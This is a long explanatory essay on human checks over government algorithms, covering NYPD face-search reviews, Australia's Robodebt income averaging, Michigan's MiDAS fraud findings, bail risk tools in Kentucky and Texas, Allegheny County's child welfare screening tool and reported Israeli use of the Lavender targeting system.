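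New York's case also fails the second condition, but for a different reason from Washington County's. The department had adopted and published its safeguard, but staff skipped the step it required while the written rule stayed the same, so anyone reading the policy would have thought the check was in place. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* policy (2026), updated in February, still states that a face search alone is not probable cause for an arrest, but a detective who receives an unreviewed match may not know that staff skipped the review.

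One advantage of a required approval over a recommended threshold is that an inspector can count the searches that lack a supervisor's sign-off. The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and the police said they were reviewing the report.

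## Welfare debts in Australia and Michigan: human checks taken out

Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan removed a human check altogether, whereas police staff in New York skipped one that the rules still required. The welfare agencies built systems that could decide that a person owed money, or had committed fraud, without any official looking at the case. They did this by changing who had to investigate a mismatch between two sets of records and what happened if the person did not reply, rather than by moving a threshold.

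### How officials used to handle a mismatch

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report each worker's total earnings to the tax office, often for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had compared the two sets of figures for years before it started the scheme that became known as Robodebt.

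A mismatch used to start an investigation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described the process in its 2023 report, whose overview the law blog barnoldlaw reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year, staff picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and asked the recipient about the difference. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required employers to provide more precise payment records. The department could raise a debt only after this investigation.

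From 2015 the department kept the data match but dropped most of the investigation. It sent recipients the tax office's figure, and they had to explain any difference, usually online. If a recipient did not reply, or could not show that the figure was misleading, the department divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. Where the average was too high for the benefit paid, the department raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

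The department also went back about five years instead of one. It planned 866,857 reviews for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013, which would have taken its officers 43 years at the old pace.

### How A$26,000 of honest earnings became a debt

A hypothetical worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, and then lost the job. From January to June the worker earned nothing, truthfully reported this and lived on income support. Australia's financial year runs from July to June, so the tax office held a single figure of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

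Suppose the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
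| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| **Debt** | **A$0** | **A$5,850** |

With the 10% penalty, the department would have demanded A$6,435 from someone who had followed every rule.

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone else, who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid that income from January onwards. The tax office's total is the same for both people. An official can tell them apart by checking payslips or calling the employer, which is why the old process included those steps.

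The result also depended on the dates the employer gave the tax office. If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, the department could have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

Peter Whiteford, who analysed income averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method was especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Averaging would make a student who lived on benefits until December and started full-time work in January appear to have worked all year.

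### When nobody replied

The department had previously raised a debt only after an officer found evidence for it, but now it did so unless the recipient provided evidence to the contrary. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so officials could expect most cases to be settled by default.

Many people had good reasons for not replying. The department wrote to the postal address or online account it had on file, and someone who had left income support years earlier might have moved or stopped checking the account. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Those who responded might need payslips from five years before, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months.

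Replying could also lead to a debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. The worker in the example could truthfully have confirmed A$26,000, the correct total. The department gave no warning that it would then average that amount.

In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Each week it contacted as many people as its officers used to investigate in a year. According to the Royal Commission, by 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

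### What the lawyers advised and what Cabinet read

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. Its lawyers considered the idea in late 2014 and were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the Social Security Act, which based a person's entitlement on their actual income in each fortnight. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

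In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers in a paper on the proposal that Social Services believed the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March the warning was gone. The draft for Cabinet said that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income, and it did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. Changing the law would have meant changing the basis for people's benefits years after they had received them, and the Royal Commission thought that Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted this.

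Two inquiries disagree about how many people knew the proposal was misleading. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped or no longer needed a new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which followed 35 days of private hearings, judged most of the officials less harshly. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. But it accepted that two other Human Services officials honestly thought they were automating an old practice, and noted that the Royal Commission had accepted this too.

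The National Anti-Corruption Commission also cleared Morrison, concluding that he was entitled to rely on officials' assurance that no legislation was necessary. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in a single budget submission, and ministers on the committee worked mainly from summaries that another department had written. Cabinet approval was itself a human check, and it failed partly because ministers had little time and saw only what officials chose to show them.

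Robodebt meets the four conditions for the most worrying kind of reconfiguration, though the first is less clear than the others. Official papers had described the old reviews as a manual process of gathering information from recipients and third parties, but the department had not promised the public that it would keep them that way. The law was a stronger safeguard because it tied benefits to actual fortnightly income. As for the other three conditions, the department changed its rules, the change weakened the protection, and the government announced the measure in its 2015 budget without explaining that officials would stop checking before they raised a debt. In 2017 ministers still insisted that the system had not changed.

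### Almost three more years

In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging went wrong. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

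Instead, Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient did not provide information. The lawyer cited no statute or case. Officials gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the proposal to address the concerns raised in it.

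The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised the system's technical problems but accepted that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited that report whenever anyone questioned the scheme. Nine years later, the anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman.

In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised and did not act on it. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that an average could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income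 had been steady. Debts based on averaging alone ended on 19 November 2019, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. The government settled the second case soon afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

### Refunds, compensation and corruption findings

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for A$112 million. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved that settlement in 2021, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

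The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. Lawyers reopened the case, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The total matches the sum of both settlements and the A$1.751 billion, so it probably already includes the refunds.

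The new compensation averages A$3,800 per person. The government planned to pay it before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, 2026). The company that funded the class action has appealed over its own share, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

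Holding individuals to account took almost as long. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in July 2023. In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action, but it had to reconsider after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. It eventually found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It referred neither for prosecution, because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions the two made during the investigation and the remaining evidence was not strong enough. It also agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", which it distinguished from corruption.

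### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency started using a US$47 million computer system, MiDAS, in 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with other records, such as the wages employers reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud by itself.

Such a finding carried a heavier penalty than Robodebt's 10%. At the time, state law allowed the agency to demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, with interest. Someone overpaid by US$1,000 could therefore owe US$5,000 before interest.

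The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has published two very different error rates, and news reports usually quote the higher one, 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 automatic fraud findings in 2016 and reversed 20,965. After Sander Levin, a member of Congress, demanded a review of the rest, the agency extended its review to every unappealed fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

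| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automatic, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the system, then passed to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because they come from the same review. If the 40,195 cases include the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the automatic findings that it had not looked at in 2016. The first batch may have contained weaker cases, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

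Cases with a human investigator were therefore reversed about half as often as cases without one. Some of that difference may be due to the cases themselves, since the system may have passed on those with clearer signs of fraud. Even so, the agency later reversed 44% of the cases that investigators handled, or about 9,900, which is a poor result for a human check. Investigators began with a case that the computer had already marked as suspicious, much as British police operators begin with faces that the software has picked out.

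In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that claimants had been overpaid and still owed money, but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than an 85% error rate suggests. But the heavy penalty depended on intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is hardly evidence of intent, since the claimant may not have seen it.

Other reversals involved the same mistake as Robodebt on a smaller scale. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. Someone who worked in January and claimed unemployment benefit in March could appear to have committed fraud.

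In 2015 the agency stopped making fully automatic findings and began requiring employees to review and issue findings, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It later refunded more than US$20.8 million. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017, Bridge Michigan reports, and in autumn 2022 it settled a class action for US$20 million.

Michigan fits the definition of reconfiguration less well than Australia, because the agency bought a new system instead of changing the rules of an old one. The 2015 reform, in which the agency restored a human check, is the clearer example. MiDAS kept running after that, which shows that the agency could have required human approval from the start.

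### Savings

Both agencies had legitimate reasons to automate. They overpay some people, some claimants lie, and officers' time costs money. The Australian government expected a budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

The estimate for the first three financial years was A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 for every mismatch, including those where the person owed nothing. But officers had already investigated the 20,000 most promising files from each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions. By the time of the commission's report, the scheme had cost A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt*, and the second class action settlement has since added nearly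 as much again.

The department could have lawfully saved some of this effort by using software to find the mismatches and send the first letter, as long as it raised a debt only when payslips, bank statements or an employer's records supported it. This would have recovered less money than was budgeted, but much of the budgeted amount was never owed.

In Michigan, automation brought in a great deal of money. The fund that received the agency's penalties and interest grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, MIRS News Service reports. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, and the agency paid part of its refunds from the same fund. The figure is a bad measure of the system's success because a wrongful penalty raises it as much as a deserved one.

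Michigan's unemployment agency has also checked too little. During the Covid-19 pandemic it paid up to US$8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, and for a time it had turned off a tool that looked for suspicious ones, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. The governor then ordered the agency to use that tool or a similar one consistently. The tool is meant to pick out claims that need further review before the agency pays them. A false positive can delay payment, which is serious for someone without wages, but it does not by itself leave anyone with a debt or a finding of fraud.

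### "We have always done this"

Australian ministers and officials argued that averaging was nothing new, which was partly true. The Royal Commission found that officers had used it in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. The anti-corruption commission heard evidence of a longstanding practice of averaging "as a last resort", when an officer had examined the case thoroughly and still could not find enough information.

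Robodebt used the same arithmetic as the old practice and still called it a "last resort". The phrase had meant that an officer had tried everything else, but under Robodebt it could mean that a letter had gone to an old address and nobody had replied. Officers' investigations used to screen out people like the worker with A$26,000, whose employer could have confirmed when the job ended. Without those investigations, averaging was applied to many of the people for whom it was wrong.

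The old practice may also have been partly unlawful. The Solicitor-General advised that an average needed supporting evidence of steady income. A recipient's agreement might provide that evidence, but an officer's failure to find any records would not. If so, the department automated a legal mistake it had already been making in a small number of cases.

### The right to object

People in both places could challenge a decision, and the Michigan figures allow a rough test of whether this protected those with a good case. For the period under review, the agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that people had resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which they had not appealed, so only about 7% of cases went to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, appeals upheld the fraud finding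 only 8% of the time.

The agency's own review later reversed about 70% of the cases in which nobody had appealed, so that 8% probably didn't exaggerate the system's errors much, even though one would expect people with strong cases to appeal more often. Most wrongly accused people had evidently not appealed. One reason, the auditor found, was that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so they missed the deadline.

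In Australia, appeals helped some of the people who brought them but almost no one else. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's orders in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where it could have obtained a ruling on the method. The tribunal did not publish these lower-level decisions, so later recipients could not find them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so many people could not have known there was anything to challenge.

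The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain in plain language when and how they automate decisions, and that they publish the rules their software follows so that independent experts can examine them. Anyone who had read Robodebt's rules in 2015 could have worked through an example like the one above in a few minutes. The commission also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant welfare decisions. Some US courts have gone further and required public notice before an agency changes a benefits formula.

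### What was deliberate and what was careless

Many of Robodebt's faults came from haste. The department launched the online system nationally before properly evaluating the pilots and without testing the screens on the people who would use them. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted one job twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Nobody seems to have asked what entitled the department to charge the 10% penalty, which required evidence that the person had broken a reporting rule. The anti-corruption commission blamed unrealistic deadlines and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law".

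The agency deliberately took officers out of the process, because the projected savings depended on it. It also chose to leave out the phone number. According to the anti-corruption commission's findings, Withnell's false assurances in 2015 and Wilson's conduct towards the Ombudsman in 2017 were also deliberate.

Murphy's "stuff-up" plausibly explains how many officials came to support the scheme in 2015, but it fits 2018 less well. By then the department had seen the press reports and repeatedly lost at the tribunal, yet it carried on without asking a higher body to decide whether averaging was lawful. An official could still have sincerely believed that it was, but could hardly have been unaware of the doubt.

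There is less evidence about what officials intended in Michigan. According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS was designed to run without human oversight, so leaving out the check was a decision. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system had trouble importing data and often issued accusations based on incomplete information. That fault and the poor notices look like carelessness.

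The share of unemployed people in Michigan who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40% to 27%. Steve Gray, a lawyer for claimants who helped to expose the scandal and ran the agency from 2019, suspected that the agency's system was to blame, and told Bridge Michigan that the fall "was baked into the system". But the state had also passed laws in 2011 that restricted who could claim, which would have lowered the share whatever software the agency used, and nobody has separated the two effects.

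## Bail and child welfare tools: local decision rules and staff overrides

Officials in American bail courts and at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania made the final decisions and often overrode the tools' recommendations. The main rules they worked under were public. By contrast, Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system took officials out of individual decisions, and ICE officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain.

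### One set of scores, two counties

The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, adds up points for nine factors. The weights come from 750,000 past observations and are the same in every court that uses the tool, but local officials set the decision matrix. This table shows part of the matrix in two invented counties.

| Risk of missing court | Risk of new arrest | First county's advice | Second county's advice |
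| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Release | Release |
| High | Low | Release with text reminders | Release with weekly check-ins |
| Medium | Medium | Release with monthly check-ins | Release with an ankle monitor |
| Low | High | Release with weekly check-ins | Hold a detention hearing |

A defendant rated medium on both scales phones an officer once a month in the first county but wears a monitor in the second. Both counties read the scores correctly, but the first may have more staff to supervise people, or its officials may accept more risk.

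Places also differ in which advice reaches the judge. In Travis County, Texas, an officer scores the defendant and often recommends release or detention. But *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) mentions the officer passing the recommendation to the judge only when it is for release.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

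Albright studied judges in Kentucky, which has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Before House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, an officer interviewed the defendant, phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The bill required the officer to state the risk level and added the recommendation shown here.

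| Points | Risk level | Advice before 8 June 2011 | Advice afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | Low | None | No money bail |
| 6 to 13 | Moderate | None | No money bail |
| 14 to 24 | High | None | None |

Kentucky's rule uses one score, so it is simpler than a full matrix, but the legislature revised it as a county would revise a matrix, by changing the decisions attached to scores and leaving the scoring alone. Lawmakers were responding to a decade of growth in the number of people incarcerated. They published the new rule as a statute, so any defence lawyer could cite it. The change therefore does not meet the fourth condition for the most worrying kind of reconfiguration, and it added a protection for most defendants.

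According to Albright, the law referred to low and moderate risk, and the court agency's own tool defined those levels in points. The agency had changed its scoring method that March, and judges heard only the level. The statute's one weak point was that the agency could later have moved the boundary between moderate and high, changing who got the recommendation without going back to the legislature, much as the Bureau of Prisons did with PATTERN. The court agency did not change the scoring for the next two years.

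### Who should choose the cut-off

About 90% of Kentucky cases scored below 14 and so qualified for release without money bail. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched judges' existing practice, while a cut-off of 2 would have been harsher. Any of these three cut-offs could be used with the same risk scores, which is why Albright calls the choice of 14 a normative decision.

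Some scoring systems avoid this choice. A housing programme with 200 available flats can rank applicants by need and stop at the 200th. Bail has no fixed number of releases. Judges can release as many or as few people as they like, so someone has to decide how many missed court dates and new arrests are worth accepting to keep people out of jail.

If choosing the number is a value judgement, there is a good case for leaving it to officials whom the public can remove from office. Local residents live with the crimes that released defendants commit, and they also pay for the jail and lose neighbours and workers to it. Local officials also know things a developer elsewhere may not, such as whether defendants can reach the courthouse by bus.

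But the public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, while nobody can prove that a person who was detained would have behaved well if released. Officials who fear losing their posts therefore have a reason to detain too many people, and the detainees are badly placed to object.

According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely in the few weeks before the vote to follow a tool's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This response to public scrutiny brought little benefit to public safety, since rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

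Local choice also leads to unequal treatment, as in the example of the two invented counties. Unequal treatment is easier to defend for check-ins than for detention, because a defendant's right to reasonable bail does not depend on the county. A state could limit the inequality by specifying when a matrix may never recommend detention and letting counties choose the lesser conditions.

### How far judges followed the advice

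The effect of a recommendation is unusually easy to isolate in Kentucky because the advice changed while the risk scores stayed the same. ICE changed both at once. Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law also required police to stop arresting people for certain minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences. Including them could have made judges appear to change their behaviour when the mix of defendants had changed instead.

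The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The 50% figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because some judges had not been hearing the risk level before the law required it, so they gained new information as well as a recommendation.

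To separate the two, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the 14-point boundary. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because officers described them as moderate risk. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail, the 6.2-point difference amounts to an increase of roughly 40%. Albright estimates that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made these borderline defendants 30% to 40% more likely to avoid money bail.

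Albright argues that a recommendation can sway judges who already know the risk level because it gives them some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. The figures for people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors support this explanation. Any judge could see that these people were low risk, so the tool added almost no information, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

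Even so, judges overrode the law's new recommendation about half the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose 15 points from 31%, so around 54% still faced money bail or detention. That override rate is far above the range Northpointe considers normal for COMPAS. Kentucky judges could override easily because they only had to give the officer a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough.

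Overrides then became more common. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who compared Kentucky's bail decisions before and after the law, found that release without money bail initially rose by 13 points, close to Albright's figure. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, The Intercept (2020) reports. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. This happened without a repeal of the law or a change to the cut-off.

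The effect in Texas was smaller and faded faster. Travis County began scoring most defendants on 14 January 2013, without advertising the date. Sloan and colleagues compared people booked just before and just after that date, the method Hausman used for ICE. Release without money bail rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the share of defendants held for more than two days fell by about 3 points. The gains went mainly to poor defendants. Violent rearrests did not increase, but non-violent ones may have risen slightly.

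After about two months, the release rate was back where it had started. That finding is less certain than the initial jump, because the method is most reliable close to the date of the change and other things could have changed later. Travis County had trained its judges and officers around the time it introduced the tool, and their interest may have worn off. The county also introduced the scores and the recommendations together, so the study measures their combined effect.

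Virginia used risk scores in felony sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the advice. Imprisonment did not detectably fall, and public safety did not detectably improve.

Whether those departures were mistakes depends on the purpose of sentencing. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter term because of immaturity, even though young people are more likely to reoffend, is pursuing a goal the tool doesn't measure. This justification is weaker for bail, where the only legal questions are whether the person will come to court and whether the public will be safe, because bail tools predict outcomes close to these.

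Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. Overrides can also be unfair. The wider racial gap that Albright found in Kentucky arose because judges overrode lenient advice more often for Black defendants and because judges in whiter counties followed that advice more closely.

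### Allegheny County's "mandatory" investigations

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, did better. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which to send for investigation, or "screen in". In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on records of past child welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health.

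For each child in a call, the tool predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will report the child again. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores because a fault in its database queries returned zeros where families had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse, which left 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. Staff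 investigated about 45% of these calls both before and after the launch.

| Calls | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Recalculated as mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated as mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | Around 30% |

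The first two rows show that the tool changed which calls staff investigated. The other rows show that staff also used their own judgment. Staff and supervisors together rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels, and they rejected wrong labels more often than correct ones. They also investigated calls with misleadingly low scores about twice as often as other calls with similar displayed scores. Among the families investigated, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with misleadingly low scores, compared with 15% of the others. An investigator's decision to open a case does not prove abuse, but it suggests that staff had spotted real problems the displayed score missed.

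Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, calls with inflated scores went to investigation about as often as calls with correct ones. At the top, staff still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled mandatory. They might have investigated some of them anyway, since a call can be alarming whatever the score. But an unnecessary investigation frightens a family and has few consequences for the worker, whereas missing a case of abuse may end the worker's career. Albright's explanation for Kentucky judges could apply here too.

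Staff were well placed to judge these cases. They could open the original records, which still held the history that the tool was counting as zero, and they had time to read them. Most importantly, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also caution that most errors were small and that the episode was not a planned experiment. Some scores differed only because the facts on file changed after the call, for example when investigators identified a different perpetrator.

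### Does human oversight excuse a bad tool?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance papers and documents about particular tools that treat human oversight as a safeguard. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress officials' discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

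Green first objects that most research finds people bad at overseeing algorithms. They defer to wrong advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations of the output reliably fix this. It is also odd for an agency to buy a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

The second objection is that the promise of oversight leads people to accept a doubtful tool. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that the court's worries about errors and bias still apply if it is.

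Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-level staff. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, their chief faulted the detectives and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detectives had investigated badly, but their superiors had chosen to give them a system that the same chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

The Allegheny result counts against the first objection, and Green cites it as contrary evidence. Staff can catch a tool's errors if they have independent information and the experience to use it. Bail judges are less able to do this. A Kentucky judge heard a summary over the phone and decided in minutes, usually without learning whether a detained defendant would have come to court. An agency could bring the Allegheny arrangement closer to Kentucky's by cutting the time per call or hiding the original records, while still promising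 staff full discretion.

The second objection is stronger. Allegheny County defended its tool partly by saying that workers' discretion would leave "few, if any, unintended adverse effects". The study only partly supports that claim, because staff still investigated many wrongly labelled families. Staff also seem to have worked around individual bad scores without noticing the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the screen had shown the tool's inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

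Staff also cannot use overrides to settle whether the tool should count a family's use of public services at all. Poorer families tend to use these services more and so have longer records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among calls the tool should have labelled mandatory, staff investigated at similar rates in poor and better-off neighbourhoods. This is reassuring about the staff, but the comparison relies on the recalculated score, so it cannot show whether that score is fair to poor families.

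None of this justifies removing the override. If the county had strictly enforced its "mandatory" label, it would have investigated all of the wrongly labelled families instead of 57% of them. Green does not want full automation either, but wants agencies to prove in advance that their staff can oversee a tool, then seek approval from the public or an elected body.

That proof is hard to get before launch. Green suggests laboratory trials, first with lay people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff may treat a made-up call differently from a real report of abuse, and feeding false scores to a working hotline would be unethical. Laboratory trials could still rule out the worst arrangements, such as screens that lead people to follow the score regardless of what it is. To evaluate the others, an agency needs to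 keep the score its staff saw, the data behind it and the decision they made. Allegheny County kept enough of this for outside researchers to assess whether its overrides improved decisions.

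## The Israeli military: a reported targeting threshold and a supplier's cut-off

The Israeli military reportedly used software called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Nobody has published records for it like Allegheny County's, and almost everything the public knows about its settings comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The military denies their central claims.

In a separate case in 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft confirmed part of the reporting, so the evidence is stronger than it is for Lavender, but it doesn't settle the dispute over that system.

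### What six officers said about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. They said the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. A high score, they said, made someone a potential target.

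At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said commanders constantly demanded more targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The number of people marked changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers.

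Officers still checked that each target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

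The army also set a limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. One officer put the limit at 15 and another at 20. B. said it dropped to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a home with a whole family inside. He said it then went up again.

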